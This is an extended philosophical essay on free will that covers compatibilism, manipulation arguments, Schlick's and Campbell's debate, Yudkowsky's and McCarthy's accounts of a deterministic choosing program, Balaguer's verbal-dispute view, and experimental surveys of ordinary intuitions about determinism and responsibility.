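Kokko grants that a probability of 95 per cent often has the same practical consequences as certainty, but points out that the improbable outcome is likely to occur sometimes over many repetitions. If choices are independent, an agent with a 95 per cent chance of following the best reasons each time is more likely than not to go against them at least once in 14 choices, and will do so about five times in 100 on average. Kokko thinks the agent lacks control to whatever extent chance affects the outcome.

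But determining the lapses would not necessarily give the agent more control. Suppose that this agent has five lapses in 100 choices, and that tiredness or a passing mood determines each of them. That would explain why each lapse happens when it does, but tiredness isn't a reason to lie, so the agent has no more control over the lapses than if they were undetermined. Having fewer lapses would help. Kokko's argument shows that an agent who is certain to follow the best reasons cannot be making undetermined choices between better and worse options. It does not show that only such an agent is free, and no human being is certain to follow the best reasons.

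Free will in this sense can exist in a deterministic world, and also in a thoroughly probabilistic one where reasons make a large enough difference to the chances of how a person acts. Hobart's claim that free will is inconceivable without determination is therefore too strong.

In a partly lawless world, whether Alice is responsive to reasons depends on how much is lawless. Suppose the past and the laws imply only that the chance of her following her best reasons is somewhere between 90 and 100 per cent. Then no exact chance exists, but she is still responsive to reasons. If the past and the laws imply nothing at all about which option she takes, she might still follow her reasons every time. But responsiveness also depends on what she would have done if her reasons had been different, and it is hard to see what would make it true that she would then have told the truth. For a compatibilist,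 a world that is neither deterministic nor governed by chance offers no advantage, and may make free will harder to explain.

Sekatskaya and Schurz (2021), in *Alternative Possibilities and the Meaning of ‘Can’*, add an account of the ability to do otherwise, with one version for deterministic worlds and another for indeterministic worlds. It relies on a person's personality frame, roughly their settled convictions and higher-order desires, such as wanting to be someone who keeps promises. In a deterministic world, a person could have acted differently if, given a slightly different past or a small miracle, a different desire that fitted the same frame would have led to a different act. In an indeterministic world, the different desire could have arisen spontaneously from the same past, so neither is necessary.

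Their example is Mary, who thinks carefully about whether to cheat and decides not to. If everything about her up to that moment left both options open, it can seem a matter of luck that she did not cheat. They answer that physics might allow many things that she could not freely have done. If Mary's values rule out cheating altogether, cheating is not an option for her, even if physics allows it. They say her decision is then not a matter of luck, although it is not determined.

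This narrows the range of luck without removing it. Lying and telling the truth both fit Alice's personality, since she fears rows and values honesty, and it was not up to her which desire arose. That answer will not satisfy a libertarian who wants Alice herself to settle whether she lies. Compatibilists can reply that they never claimed she could, only that whatever she does comes from her own motives, through a process that would have responded to better reasons.

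### Turnspits and manipulators

Kant called this sort of freedom a "wretched subterfuge". In the *Critique of Practical Reason* (1788), he objected to calling an act free because its causes lie inside the agent, when those causes depend on a past that is no longer in the agent's power. He said such freedom is no better than that of a turnspit, a device for roasting meat that moves by itself once wound up.

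Kant's turnspit objection has some force against Hume's definition alone. Responsiveness to reasons is a better answer to it, because Alice changes what she does in light of what is at stake, whereas a turnspit does not slow down when the meat is burning. Kant would say that she still did not control the past on which her response depends. The Consequence Argument rests on the same thought, and compatibilists have the same replies to it.

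Pereboom tries to break the stalemate with a series of four cases. In each, a man called Plum kills a man called White for selfish reasons. Plum weighs his reasons first, and his deliberation would have responded to stronger reasons against the killing.

1. Neuroscientists control Plum's reasoning from moment to moment with a device like a radio, making it selfish.
2. Neuroscientists programmed Plum at the start of his life so that he would often reason selfishly, and so kill White.
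3. Strict training in Plum's household and community gave him the same selfish character when he was too young to resist.
4. Plum is an ordinary person in a deterministic world, and his selfishness results from the past and the laws in the usual way.

Most people think that Plum is not responsible in the first case. Pereboom finds no difference between one case and the next that could make Plum responsible, so he concludes that Plum is not responsible in the fourth case either. He argues that the best explanation is that factors beyond Plum's control determine what Plum does in all four cases.

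One reply is that manipulation differs from ordinary determinism. Fischer and Ravizza require that an agent's way of deciding be his own, and Plum's may not be if neuroscientists are running his reasoning from moment to moment. This is plausible about the first case but less so about the second, where Plum has lived his whole life with the character he was given. Sekatskaya and Schurz, whose theory relies on a settled personality, leave open what to say about someone whose personality another person has changed. Another possible difference is that manipulation, unlike ordinary determinism, involves someone's plan for Plum. Pereboom answers that we would judge Plum the same way if a machine that nobody had designed produced his reasoning.

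Other compatibilists start from the claim that ordinary people are responsible in a deterministic world. If the cases really are alike, they argue, then Plum is responsible in the first case too, however odd that seems. They can add that it seems odd partly because we imagine someone whose mind no longer works properly, whereas the case requires that Plum still understands what he is doing and could have been moved by better reasons.

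Determinism also seems unlikely to be the source of the trouble. Suppose that the neuroscientists' device gives Plum a 95 per cent chance of deciding to kill White, and he does. Few people who excused him when the device determined his decision would blame him now because of the remaining five per cent. We seem to be troubled that he did not make himself selfish. This is Strawson's complaint, and it applies equally in a world with chance. If so, manipulation cases are a reason to doubt that anyone is ultimately responsible, but not a reason to prefer libertarian free will to the compatibilist kind.

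### Changing the subject

A remaining objection is that compatibilists have described something real but given it the wrong name. Van Inwagen complains that words in this debate have changed their meaning. He uses "compatibilism" for the view that people could be able to act otherwise even if determinism were true, but he thinks that by 2009 many philosophers had come to use it for the view that *moral responsibility* is compatible with determinism. Many of them would agree with him that determinism rules out the ability to act otherwise, and would add only that responsibility does not require it.

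This affects how much we can learn from surveys of philosophers. In an online survey that year, 59 per cent accepted or leaned towards compatibilism, about 14 per cent favoured libertarianism and about 12 per cent thought there is no free will. Van Inwagen suspects that a large proportion of the compatibilists used the word differently than he does.

Compatibilists offer an account of the control that people need to deserve praise or blame, so if free will is that control, they have not changed the subject. They would be changing it only if such control required, by definition, that the past leave more than one future open. Kokko thinks that ordinary intuitions do tend to require open futures, but that they also require our choices to follow reliably from our reasons, and that no choice can fully meet both demands. If so, our intuitions together describe something impossible, as the dilemma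 suggests. Kokko proposes to keep reliable dependence on reasons, because it makes a difference to people's lives, and to drop strictly open futures, because they add only the risk of choosing badly for no reason.

Someone who thinks free will requires open futures will see this as giving up free will and keeping the name. A compatibilist can answer that we often keep a word after learning that some of our beliefs about its object were false. People kept talking about atoms after physicists had split them, although "atom" comes from a Greek word for something that cannot be cut.

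## The question as a confusion to be dissolved

Libertarians and compatibilists disagree about what free will requires, but both think that "Did Alice lie freely?" has an answer. Other writers think the question comes from a confusion. In *Dissolving the Question* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence and human reasoning, distinguishes three things one can do with a puzzling question. His main example is whether a tree that falls in a forest makes a sound if nobody hears it.

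There are three ways to respond to the question of whether a falling tree makes a sound when no one is around. One can argue for yes or no. One can reject the question by pointing out that both sides expect the same vibrations in the air and the same absence of listeners, so they disagree only about the word "sound". Or one can dissolve it by explaining why it seems to need an answer, until nothing is left to answer.

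Yudkowsky thinks that rejecting a question is not enough, because "proving that you are confused may not make you feel any less confused." Galen Strawson, for example, is certain that ultimate responsibility is impossible, yet admits that he can't really accept this himself. A proof that free will is impossible doesn't explain what goes on in the head of someone who believes in it. If our ancestors had more children because they believed in free will, that would explain why the belief spread, but not how a brain produces it.

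For the tree, Yudkowsky imagines a simple network in which outer units stand for particular facts, such as whether the air vibrates and whether anyone hears, and a central unit stands for "sound". The central unit is a useful shortcut because the outer facts usually occur together. When they don't, every outer unit can have a settled value while the central one does not, and this feels like an unanswered question. To dissolve the question of free will, we would need a similar explanation of why Alice's choice seems neither fixed nor random. One candidate is a confusion about words, and another is the way minds make choices.

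### Laws that describe and laws that compel

Moritz Schlick trained as a physicist and led the Vienna Circle, a group of philosophers and scientists who regarded claims that no observation could test as meaningless. In *Problems of Ethics* (1930), he called the endless debate about free will "one of the greatest scandals of philosophy" and blamed it on a confusion about laws:

1. The laws of a state compel people. A law against theft threatens those who want to steal.
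2. The laws of nature only describe what happens. The laws of planetary motion don't force a planet to go anywhere against its wishes.
3. Because we use the word "law" for both, we imagine that the laws of nature compel us too.
4. Compulsion takes away freedom, so we conclude that an act that follows from the laws of nature cannot be free.
5. We then look for freedom in acts that escape the laws of nature.

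Schlick thought that the opposite of freedom is compulsion, and that the opposite of being subject to natural law is chance. Alice would have been unfree if someone had threatened her into lying, but nobody did, and the psychological laws that describe how her fear led to the lie did not compel her.

Schlick argued that responsibility needs no other freedom because, when we ask who is responsible, we want to know whom to punish or reward. On his view, punishment is worthwhile only if it improves future behaviour, so the responsible person is the one whose motives led to the act and might change. Alice is responsible for lying because a reproach could make her more honest. If someone had threatened her into lying, we would blame that person, whose behaviour is what we need to change. If her lie had no cause at all, there would be no motive for a reproach to change. Schlick therefore accepted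 the dilemma's claim that chance rules out responsibility and rejected only its claim that determination by the past does.

Bonicalzi, in *Free Will: A Pseudo-Problem?* (2024), praises Schlick's clarity and notes that some philosophers still defend his forward-looking view of punishment. But she thinks he did not leave metaphysics behind, because his solution was much like Hume's. She also doubts that separating the two meanings of "law" is enough to end the debate, because the debate has continued since he wrote. Karl Popper called Schlick's belief that there is nothing between determinism and chance "clearly absurd". If causes can make their effects likely without making them certain, a reproach could make Alice less likely to lie again without determining what she does. Schlick's account of responsibility would then work in a world with some indeterminism.

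Schlick was right that a law of nature does not push anyone, but van Inwagen's Consequence Argument doesn't depend on laws pushing people. It requires only that the past and the laws together imply that Alice will lie, and that nobody has a choice about the past or the laws. A follower of Schlick could reply that if laws merely summarise what happens, including what people do, perhaps we do have some choice about them. But this theory of laws is disputed, and someone who rejects it is not just misusing a word.

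### Campbell's reply

In *Is Free Will A Pseudo-Problem?* (1951), the libertarian philosopher C. A. Campbell argued that Schlick had misunderstood why people worry about determinism. According to Campbell, they think that if an unbroken chain of causes led to Alice's lie, she could not have done anything else, and that we should not blame people for what they could not help. They do not usually imagine that natural laws compel them as the police might. Their reasoning may be wrong, but it doesn't depend on confusing the two meanings of "law".

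Schlick had claimed to describe what we ordinarily mean by responsibility. Campbell tested the claim on four cases:

| Case | What follows from Schlick's account | What we ordinarily think |
|---|---|---|
| A dog steals its master's chops | Responsible, since punishment would improve its behaviour | Not responsible |
| Someone long dead caused a present harm | Not responsible, since punishment can't reach them | Possibly responsible |
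| A criminal had a terrible upbringing | As responsible as any other criminal who is equally open to reform | Less responsible |
| A sincere but muddled person endangers others out of a sense of duty | Blameworthy, since punishment might prevent a repetition | Not blameworthy, and perhaps admirable |

Bonicalzi is not fully persuaded. She thinks Schlick only needs it to be possible in principle to find the person in whom the causes of the act came together, so it doesn't matter if that person has died. Campbell had considered this reply and thought Schlick could not accept it, because on Schlick's view the whole point of responsibility is to control future conduct. Bonicalzi adds that a compatibilist can distinguish the muddled person from a malicious one by their motives.

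The dog is also weak evidence for libertarianism. Campbell says we excuse it because we regard its act as a link in a chain of causes. But we may excuse it because it can't understand that taking the chops is wrong, which would be a good reason even if some of a dog's acts were undetermined. The four cases are stronger evidence against Schlick's definition of responsibility than against compatibilism in general.

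Campbell's stronger point is about the words "could have acted otherwise". Schlick, like the Cambridge philosopher G. E. Moore, took them to mean that the person would have acted otherwise given a different choice or different motives. Campbell replies that almost every liar could have told the truth in this sense, since anyone who tells a lie can speak. Yet we can still ask whether the liar could have *chosen* to tell the truth. Campbell says that when we blame the liar, we mean that they could have chosen the truth with the same character and in the same circumstances.

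But Campbell admits that people who have not thought about science, religion or philosophy probably mean only that nothing would have stopped her, as a broken leg stops someone from keeping an appointment. He gives their view little weight compared with that of people who have reflected. This is awkward for him, because he has just used ordinary judgments against Schlick. He could say that reflection reveals what ordinary judgments implied all along, but a compatibilist will say it adds a new requirement.

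Both ways of speaking may be in use. Bonicalzi quotes a lecture in which Ludwig Wittgenstein imagined a man in the room below who could make him walk anywhere by turning a crank. If asked whether he was free, Wittgenstein would have said yes. He compared this with a conjuror who can make people pick a certain card. Everyone would say both that they chose the card freely and that the conjuror made them choose it. If "free" is this flexible, people can easily talk past each other. But the word's ambiguity doesn't explain why someone choosing alone and in silence strongly senses that more than one option is open.

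### A program that chooses

Yudkowsky asked his readers to work out what procedure in the mind would, "as felt from the inside", generate the debate about free will. He returned to free will in later posts, including *Thou Art Physics* and *Possibility and Could-ness*, both from June 2008. In *My summary of Eliezer’s position on free will*, a reader on the discussion site LessWrong reduced the answer to four steps. A student deciding whether to attend a lecture lists the possible actions, predicts what the world would be like after each, decides which outcome is best, and does whatever leads to it.

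A small deterministic program could do the same for Alice when her brother rings:

1. It lists the actions it can reach, which are telling the truth and lying.
2. It predicts what each would lead to. The truth would lead to a row, and the lie would lead to a quiet evening and some risk of discovery.
3. It scores the predicted outcomes, giving 7 to the truth and 9 to the lie.
4. It does the action with the higher score, so it lies.

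However many times we ran the program from the same state, it would lie. But it had to treat telling the truth as an open option in order to give it a score. If it had first reasoned, correctly, that it was going to lie, and had therefore crossed telling the truth off its list as impossible, the lie would have won without a comparison, even with a score of 2. So a program whose acts depend on its scores has to list actions that it will not take.

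On this account, "could" refers to the options that were open in the search before they were scored. Alice could have told the truth, because that was on her list and she would have done it if it had scored higher. She could not have answered in a language she had never learned, because no action on her list would have led to that. This is compatible with the fact that, given her scores, she was always going to lie.

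One reader objected to the summary's claim that people *pretend* they could do several things. The reader said we have no need to pretend, because we don't know what we will do until we finish comparing the options. The reader added that someone can predict a decision without having made it. Alice may know from experience that she will probably lie, but if she let this prediction replace the comparison, she would no longer be choosing for her reasons.

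Suppose the program keeps a record of the four steps and uses it to answer questions about itself. The record omits the electrical events that carried out the steps and everything that happened before someone switched the program on. If we ask whether the choice was already fixed when the telephone rang, the program answers no, because the record contains two open actions and nothing that excluded either. If we ask whether the choice was random, it again answers no, because the record contains a comparison between 7 and 9, and the program can work out that different scores would have led to a different act. If it had a concept of itself, it might add that the choice was neither fixed nor random because *it* had made the choice.

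The second answer is correct if "random" means without a reason. The first rests on a mistaken inference from "nothing in my record fixed the choice" to "nothing fixed the choice". If human minds work similarly, this would explain why people look for a third kind of event.

It also improves on an older explanation. As the *Argumenta* collection recounts, Spinoza attributed the belief in free will to our limited knowledge of ourselves. But ignorance of causes can't be the whole explanation. Few of us know what goes on inside a fruit machine, and we can't predict what it will show, but we don't think the result is up to the machine. We can observe ourselves considering and comparing options, and we have no reason to think a fruit machine does this.

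### McCarthy's version

John McCarthy, the American computer scientist who coined the term "artificial intelligence", developed a similar account. He thought useful robots would have to reason about their own choices, and he wanted to express the simplest case in logic. *Simple Deterministic Free Will* (McCarthy 2002) divides a decision into a part that works out the possible actions and their consequences and a part that selects one of those actions.

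The first part uses a function, Result(*a*, *s*), which gives the situation that would follow if action *a* took place in situation *s*. This leaves open which action does take place. The second part closes the gap:

Choose(*a*₁, *a*₂, *s*) = *a*₁ if the agent prefers Result(*a*₁, *s*) to Result(*a*₂, *s*), and *a*₂ otherwise.

McCarthy adds that the agent does whatever Choose selects, which makes the whole theory deterministic. His example is greedy John, who will have two million dollars if he does *A*₁ and one million if he does *A*₂. John always prefers more money, so it follows that he does *A*₁. But to make that choice, he has to consider the situation in which he has only one million, which never happens.

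The alternatives are therefore in the theory John uses to decide, whether or not they are in the world. McCarthy thinks that people feel free because they can observe the stage at which they have identified their options. He also stresses that the situations they compare are rough descriptions, not complete states of the world. Such descriptions can leave both of Alice's answers open, as List's descriptions of people do.

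Whether an agent has this kind of free will depends on how it works as well as what it does. One program for noughts and crosses might examine the consequences of each move, while another looks up each position in a stored table. They could play identical games, but only the first would have free will in McCarthy's sense. Responsiveness to reasons depends instead on what the agent would do if the reasons were different, so a program with a large enough table might have it.

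McCarthy believed that chess programs had free will in this sense and that most animals did not. He thought that a frog seeing a fly simply reacts. To test apes, he proposed an apparatus in which an ape pushes a lever left or right to release a prize. The prize bounces through six baffles, each of which sends it one way or the other, and ends up with the ape or with a rival. The baffles can be arranged in 2⁶ = 64 ways. If an ape had practised on 32 of these and then succeeded on the other 32 without more trial and error, we could reasonably conclude that the ape was predicting the consequences of its choice.

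McCarthy leaves out praise and blame, which he thinks need a more elaborate theory, and he lets people call his notion "imitation free will". A chess program compares its options before it makes a bad move, but it hardly deserves blame for the move. If free will is the control that people need to deserve praise or blame, McCarthy has described at most part of it.

### The same choice in different worlds

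McCarthy remarks that his account would be essentially the same if the results of actions were probabilistic or followed quantum theory. We can check this by running Alice's program in the three kinds of world. In a deterministic world, it scores the truth at 7 and the lie at 9, and lies. In a fully probabilistic world, a decaying atom might have a one-in-a-hundred chance of disturbing the last step and making the program tell the truth. In a partly lawless world, the same disturbance might happen but have no probability.

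The record of the first three steps would be the same in all three worlds, listing two open actions with scores of 7 and 9 and nothing about atoms or laws. So the program would report in each world that its choice was neither fixed nor random. If we come to feel the same about our own choices in a similar way, that feeling is no evidence that we live in a world that is neither deterministic nor governed by chance, and we would feel no different if we did.

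On this view, Alice's lie raises two questions. One, about physics, is whether the past and the laws left another outcome open. The other is whether she chose to lie, which depends on whether a search of this kind took place in her mind. The feeling of choosing seems to require a single answer to both, which is why the usual answers, "fixed" and "random", both seem wrong. Finding a third kind of event would not help, because the feeling is not about physics.

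The physics would matter if it disturbed the search so often that the scores hardly affected what Alice did, because she would then hardly be choosing. Readers who discussed *My summary of Eliezer’s position on free will* disagreed about how much determinism free will requires. One said that free will depends absolutely on determinism. Another replied that control requires some determinism but not the absence of randomness. The first reader defended the claim by comparing determinism to oxygen, which a forest fire needs even though it can burn in air that also contains nitrogen.

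### Does explaining the feeling settle the question?

Explaining why Alice feels free does not show that she isn't free in the libertarian's sense, just as explaining how light from a tree leads us to see it does not show that the tree is an illusion. But if there were no tree, we would not normally see one, whereas the program would make the same record whether or not its world left both answers open. The feeling is therefore not evidence for either side. Libertarians can no longer argue that we simply experience our choices as undetermined, but they may have other arguments.

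Ayer (1954) made a similar point without a theory of how the feeling arises. He argued that if determined acts cannot be free, then feeling free does not prove that people are free, and it may show only that they don't know what causes their actions. Schlick took the feeling to be only that he would have acted differently if he had willed something else, a claim any determinist can accept.

Another LessWrong reader objected that the options a deterministic agent considers are merely hypothetical, while those of an undetermined agent are real possibilities. That difference is real, but a defender of Yudkowsky's account can reply that both agents compare descriptions of what they might do, and that the deterministic agent would not choose any better if the action it rejected had also been physically possible. Libertarians, however, never claimed that people would choose better. They want it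 to be up to Alice which possibility becomes real, and dissolving that demand would require explaining why people make it.

Yudkowsky asks for an explanation of every intuition that drives the debate, and by that standard the work is unfinished. The program explains why several options seem open, but it doesn't explain why Alice seems to deserve blame, why learning that the past determined her lie might seem to excuse her, or why the transfer principle is appealing.

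Yudkowsky also says that any lingering dissatisfaction is a sign that one has not dissolved the question. Many people who understand the program will still want to know whether Alice could *really* have told the truth. Yudkowsky could say that they haven't fully absorbed the explanation, while a libertarian could say that they are dissatisfied because a question remains. Neither the presence nor the absence of dissatisfaction would show who is right, since, as Yudkowsky warns, people may believe they are done when they have only refuted a mistake.

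The program shows that one simple design would lead to the belief, but it doesn't show that our brains have that design. McCarthy points out that people often react directly to a situation, and that practice tends to replace deliberate comparison. If his account is right, we should have less sense of open options when driving home by the usual route than when deciding whether to change jobs. This seems true, but it is not strong evidence for his account, because van Inwagen, who doesn't count automatic acts as free, would also expect it.

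### Compatibilism under another name

Another objection is that all of this is just compatibilism. McCarthy would not mind the label, since he says that free will as people experience and observe it is compatible with determinism, and he cites Locke and Hume as allies. Van Inwagen counts Schlick as a compatibilist.

A LessWrong reader used an example about a driver and a squirrel to defend the view that the question is a confusion. People ask whether the driver can choose to run over the squirrel or whether physics decides. If we replace "physics" with "personality", the question no longer seems worrying. Of course someone who loves animals brakes because of their personality. The reader concluded that physics no more takes the choice away from the driver than personality does, because the driver is part of the physical world.

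Another reader replied that libertarians mind if events outside them determine what they do, but not if events in their own brains cause their acts. This reply is fair, because the Consequence Argument is about a past before the driver or the driver's personality existed. The squirrel shows that people sometimes wrongly imagine physics as a force that pushes them around, but not that everyone who worries about determinism does.

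Dissolving the question is hard to keep distinct from compatibilism. A compatibilist answers that Alice lied freely and defends a definition of "freely", whereas someone who dissolves the question tries to explain why people want an answer without giving one. But saying that Alice could have told the truth because it was on her list gives a meaning to "could", and Campbell would object to that meaning as he objected to Moore's.

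Unlike Moore's, this meaning at least gives the right result in Lehrer's example. The person's horror of red sweets would keep them off her list, so she could not have taken one. But it is still an account of what people are able to do, and it competes with the libertarian account. If we instead say nothing about what Alice was able to do, we still have to decide whether to blame her.

### What is left once we agree on the words

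Mark Balaguer also thinks that much of the debate is about words, but he doesn't conclude that the whole problem is a confusion. In *The Metaphysical Irrelevance of the Compatibilism Debate*, he imagines that astronomers have found an object beyond Pluto and know its size, orbit and composition. Two students of language disagree about whether the ordinary meaning of "planet" covers it. If they settled this, we would know whether to call the object a planet, but we would not have learned anything about the solar system.

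In the same way, Balaguer argues, discovering what "free will" means would not tell us how people make decisions. We can ask about that directly by defining several kinds of freedom and finding out which of them people have:

- **Humean freedom** is roughly the ability to act and choose in accordance with one's desires.
- **Frankfurtian freedom**, after Harry Frankfurt, is the ability to control which of one's desires one acts on.
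- **Libertarian freedom** is making some decisions that are undetermined but not random, where the indeterminacy helps to make them so. Here "not random" means mainly that the person is the author of the decision and controls which option they choose.

The question of whether free will is compatible with determinism then nearly disappears. Humean and Frankfurtian freedom are compatible with it, because the past could determine our desires and our control over them. Libertarian freedom is incompatible with it by definition. The two sides can still disagree only about which kind deserves the name "free will". Balaguer likewise considers the Consequence Argument sound if we understand "has a choice about" as incompatibilists do and unsound if we understand it as compatibilists do. He even allows that both sides could be right in a way, since people might have libertarian freedom although the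 ordinary words "free will" refer to the Humean kind.

Balaguer rejects the idea that "free will" refers to whatever people have when they choose, just as "water" refers to whatever is in lakes and rivers. If we discovered that Martians controlled all our choices by remote control, we would conclude that we did not have free will, not that free will is control by Martians. The example is also a problem for accounts based on a search through options. If the Martians set Alice's scores, her record would still contain two open actions and a comparison, and she would still feel free.

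Balaguer extends the argument to moral responsibility. Suppose we knew that people have the kind of responsibility that requires only Humean freedom and lack the kind that requires libertarian freedom. He thinks we would then know everything about people that bears on the matter, even if we did not know which kind the words "moral responsibility" refer to. Asking which kind is fair would not help, because each kind has its own notion of fairness. But Alice's brother still has to decide whether it would be fair to stay angry with her, and that seems to be a question about how to treat someone, not only about how people use the word "fair". This does not refute Balaguer's main claim, since we would not learn how Alice made her decision by answering her brother's question.

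He does not treat the coherence of free will as a question about words in the same way. If some kind of freedom is self-contradictory, nobody has it, so finding the contradiction would tell us something about people. Since people clearly have most of the compatibilist kinds of freedom, he thinks the main question left is whether they have the libertarian kind.

Showing that determinism is false would not be enough to answer the question. Balaguer describes a claim weaker than determinism that would be just as bad for libertarians, that human decisions contain no indeterminacy that adds to anyone's freedom. This could be true in a world full of objective chances or in a partly lawless one. To refute it, libertarians would have to find an undetermined event at the right point in a decision and show that it gives the person more control. Kane's efforts of will and Aaronson's freebits are attempts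 to describe such an event, but neither explains how it would give the person control.

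## What people mean by free will: the experimental evidence

Two objections in this debate depend on what people ordinarily mean by "free will", even if, as Balaguer thinks, finding that out would tell us nothing about how people make decisions. The first, that free will is incoherent, applies to the ordinary concept only if that concept requires an act that is neither determined nor random. Otherwise, it refutes something only philosophers believe in. The second, that compatibilists change the subject, holds only if people don't ordinarily use "free will" to mean acting from one's own reasons.

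Compatibilist and incompatibilist philosophers both used to assume that ordinary people agreed with them. Robert Kane wrote that it takes clever arguments to talk people out of their natural belief that freedom conflicts with determinism, while William Lycan called compatibilism the default view. Since the early 2000s, researchers have tested such claims by describing deterministic worlds to people who have not studied the problem and asking whether anyone in them acts freely.

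### A predicted robbery

Nahmias, Morris and colleagues (2005), in *Surveying Freedom*, put such questions to students at Florida State University. They left out the word "determinism" because many students in earlier trials had taken it to mean the opposite of free will. Instead, the students read about a supercomputer that is given all the laws of nature and the state of the whole world in March 2150. From these it deduces that Jeremy, who will be born twenty years later, will rob a bank at six o'clock on 26 January 2195. Its predictions are always correct, and Jeremy robs the bank.

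Of the 21 students asked whether Jeremy robbed the bank of his own free will, 16 said he did. Other groups read that he saved a child or went jogging, or answered a different question about him. The table gives the percentage of "yes" answers.

| Question | Robs a bank | Saves a child | Goes jogging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did he act of his own free will? | 76% | 68% | 79% |
| Does he deserve blame or praise? | 83% | 88% | Not asked |
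| Could he have chosen otherwise? | 67% | 38% | 43% |

Each figure comes from a separate group of 14 to 22 students, so the figures are rough. Even if the 21 students behind the 76 per cent figure were a random sample, the true share could easily be anywhere from about 55 to 89 per cent.

But other stories gave similar results. In one, genes and upbringing completely cause everyone's beliefs and values. Identical twins raised in different families each find a wallet, and one keeps it while the other returns it. Of 34 students, 26 said that both twins acted of their own free will. In *Is Incompatibilism Intuitive?* (2006), the same researchers described a universe that repeatedly restarts from the same conditions, with the same laws, so that a woman called Jill decides to steal a necklace every time. Sixty-six per cent said that she decided of her own free will, and 77 per cent held her responsible.

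The last row of the table suggests that some people agree with Frankfurt that a person can act freely without being able to do otherwise. Most students said Jeremy saved the child freely, but most in another group said he could not have chosen to do anything else.

Nahmias and colleagues also tested stories in which someone manipulates an agent's brain to make him reach a particular decision. Almost everyone judged this agent neither free nor responsible. Pereboom argues that there is no relevant difference between manipulation and ordinary determinism, but most of the students answered as if there were one.

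### Universe A and Universe B

Nichols and Knobe (2007), in *Moral Responsibility and Determinism*, got a very different result with a more general question. Students at the University of Utah read about two universes. In Universe A, earlier events completely cause everything that happens, including decisions, so if John decides to have French fries, he had to, given the past. Universe B is the same except that the past does not completely cause human decisions, so when Mary decides to have French fries, she could have decided differently. Over 90 per cent of the students thought our universe is more like B.

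One group then had to say whether anyone in Universe A can be fully morally responsible for their actions, and 86 per cent said no. Another group read about Bill, who lives in Universe A. He wants to be with his secretary, so he sets up a device that burns down his house and kills his wife and three children. Seventy-two per cent said Bill was fully morally responsible. In a shorter version of the story, 50 per cent said he could be. The majority answers to the general question and the full story contradict each other, because Bill cannot be fully responsible if nobody in Universe A can be.

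Nichols and Knobe suspected that people's emotional reaction to the murder had affected their judgment. To test this, they asked about two other people in Universe A, a serial rapist and a man who habitually cheats on his taxes. A clear majority said that the rapist could be fully responsible, but most said that the tax cheat could not. When the same men lived in Universe B, most people said that either could be fully responsible.

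Most people may have an incompatibilist theory of responsibility and fail to apply it when a crime horrifies them. Emotion may instead be part of how people competently judge responsibility, since people with impaired emotions sometimes make very strange moral judgments. In that case, the general question would be misleading, just as asking people to state the rules of grammar is a poor way to find out how they speak. Nichols and Knobe think their results favour the first interpretation. They also told 19 people about the contradiction and asked which answer to keep. Ten kept the general principle and nine kept the judgment that Bill was responsible.

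Emotion can't be the whole explanation, because 79 per cent of the students in the earlier study said that Jeremy went jogging of his own free will, and jogging doesn't provoke outrage. The wording may matter too. Jeremy's story is about a prediction, whereas Universe A is described as one where each decision "has to happen the way that it does".

### Twenty countries

These early studies relied on small groups of American students. *For Whom Does Determinism Undermine Moral Responsibility?* (Hannikainen et al., 2019) surveyed 5,268 people in twenty countries and sixteen languages. Just under half read a description of a determined universe like Universe A, followed by the story of Bill's murders. The others read a version of Frankfurt's story, in which scientists hide a chip in Martin's brain to make sure he kills a friend, but never need to use it because he decides to do it himself.

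Neither man could have avoided killing. The difference is that the causes of Bill's decision go back to the beginning of the universe, while nothing in Martin's story says that about his. These were the results among people who passed a comprehension test:

| | Bill (determined universe) | Martin (unused chip) |
|---|---|---|
| Said that he acted freely | 47% | 82% |
| Average rating of his control, from 1 to 7 | 3.3 | 5.0 |
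| Average rating of blame, from 1 to 7 | 4.7 | 5.9 |
| Average rating of deserved punishment, from 1 to 7 | 5.0 | 6.0 |

More than half of the participants denied that Bill acted freely. On average, participants rated his control below the middle of the scale but his blame and punishment above it. If free will is the control that people need to deserve blame, then it seems that some participants either blamed Bill without thinking he had free will or took "acted freely" to mean something else.

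People in Europe, the Americas and the Middle East judged Bill and Martin very differently, but people in mainland China, Hong Kong, India and Indonesia thought the two men deserved about the same blame and punishment. Hannikainen and colleagues connect this with evidence that people in Asia more often explain behaviour by a person's situation than by their character. The idea that free agents must be the ultimate source of their acts may be more common in some cultures than in others.

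Participants also attempted three puzzles in which the first answer that comes to mind is usually wrong. For example, if five machines make five widgets in five minutes, how long do 100 machines take to make 100 widgets? (The answer is five minutes.) People who solved more of the puzzles were less likely to say that Bill acted freely. This gives some support to Campbell's view that people discover what freedom requires when they reflect. But the correlation was only −0.16, so differences in puzzle scores account for less than 3 per cent of the variation in answers about Bill.

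### Do people understand determinism?

Of those who read about Bill, 31 per cent failed the comprehension test. They said that earlier events had not brought about the murders, although in the story earlier events bring about everything. Even people who pass such tests may misunderstand determinism, and researchers have identified two common mistakes that push people's answers in opposite directions.

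The first is bypassing, the mistake of reading determinism as the claim that people's wishes and thoughts make no difference to what they do. Someone who makes it may think that in Universe A, Bill would have killed his family whatever he wanted. Chrysippus found much the same error in the idle argument. Murray and Nahmias (2012), in *Explaining Away Incompatibilist Intuitions*, argue that bypassing explains many apparently incompatibilist answers. If they are right, many people who say that nobody in Universe A is responsible are objecting to something that determinism does not imply and that compatibilists also regard as a threat to freedom.

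Carstensen's experiments suggest that people who think the mind is physical are especially likely to misread determinism in this way. They seemed to have a different concept of free will from people who think the mind is not physical, but the difference disappeared once Carstensen corrected for this misreading.

Bypassing isn't always clearly a mistake, though. Suppose someone thinks a decision must be open until the person makes it. They might agree that Bill's decisions make no difference in Universe A because they think he doesn't really make any. Their answer would then result from their incompatibilism rather than cause it.

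The second mistake is intrusion, which means adding indeterminism to a story that excludes it. *Natural Compatibilism, Indeterminism, and Intrusive Metaphysics* (Nadelhoffer, Rose and colleagues, 2020) tested for it by retelling the stories of the supercomputer and the repeating universe to 1,296 people in the United States. Some versions were about a person and others about a robot, and some described a particular act while others were general. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how likely the person or robot was to do something different. The correct answer was 0, but half of those who read about a particular act and about two-thirds of those who read a general description gave a higher number.

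People who made this mistake were much more likely to say that the person or robot had free will:

| | Said there was no chance of a different act | Said there was some chance |
|---|---|---|
| Particular act | 27% | 52% |
| General description | 13% | 45% |

The percentages are lower than in the earlier studies partly because they include robots, which few people considered free. Among those who read about a human and thought there was no chance that the person would act differently, 39 per cent said that the person was free. Nadelhoffer and colleagues conclude that many people who seemed to be compatibilists in 2005 had probably not accepted that Jeremy's act was determined.

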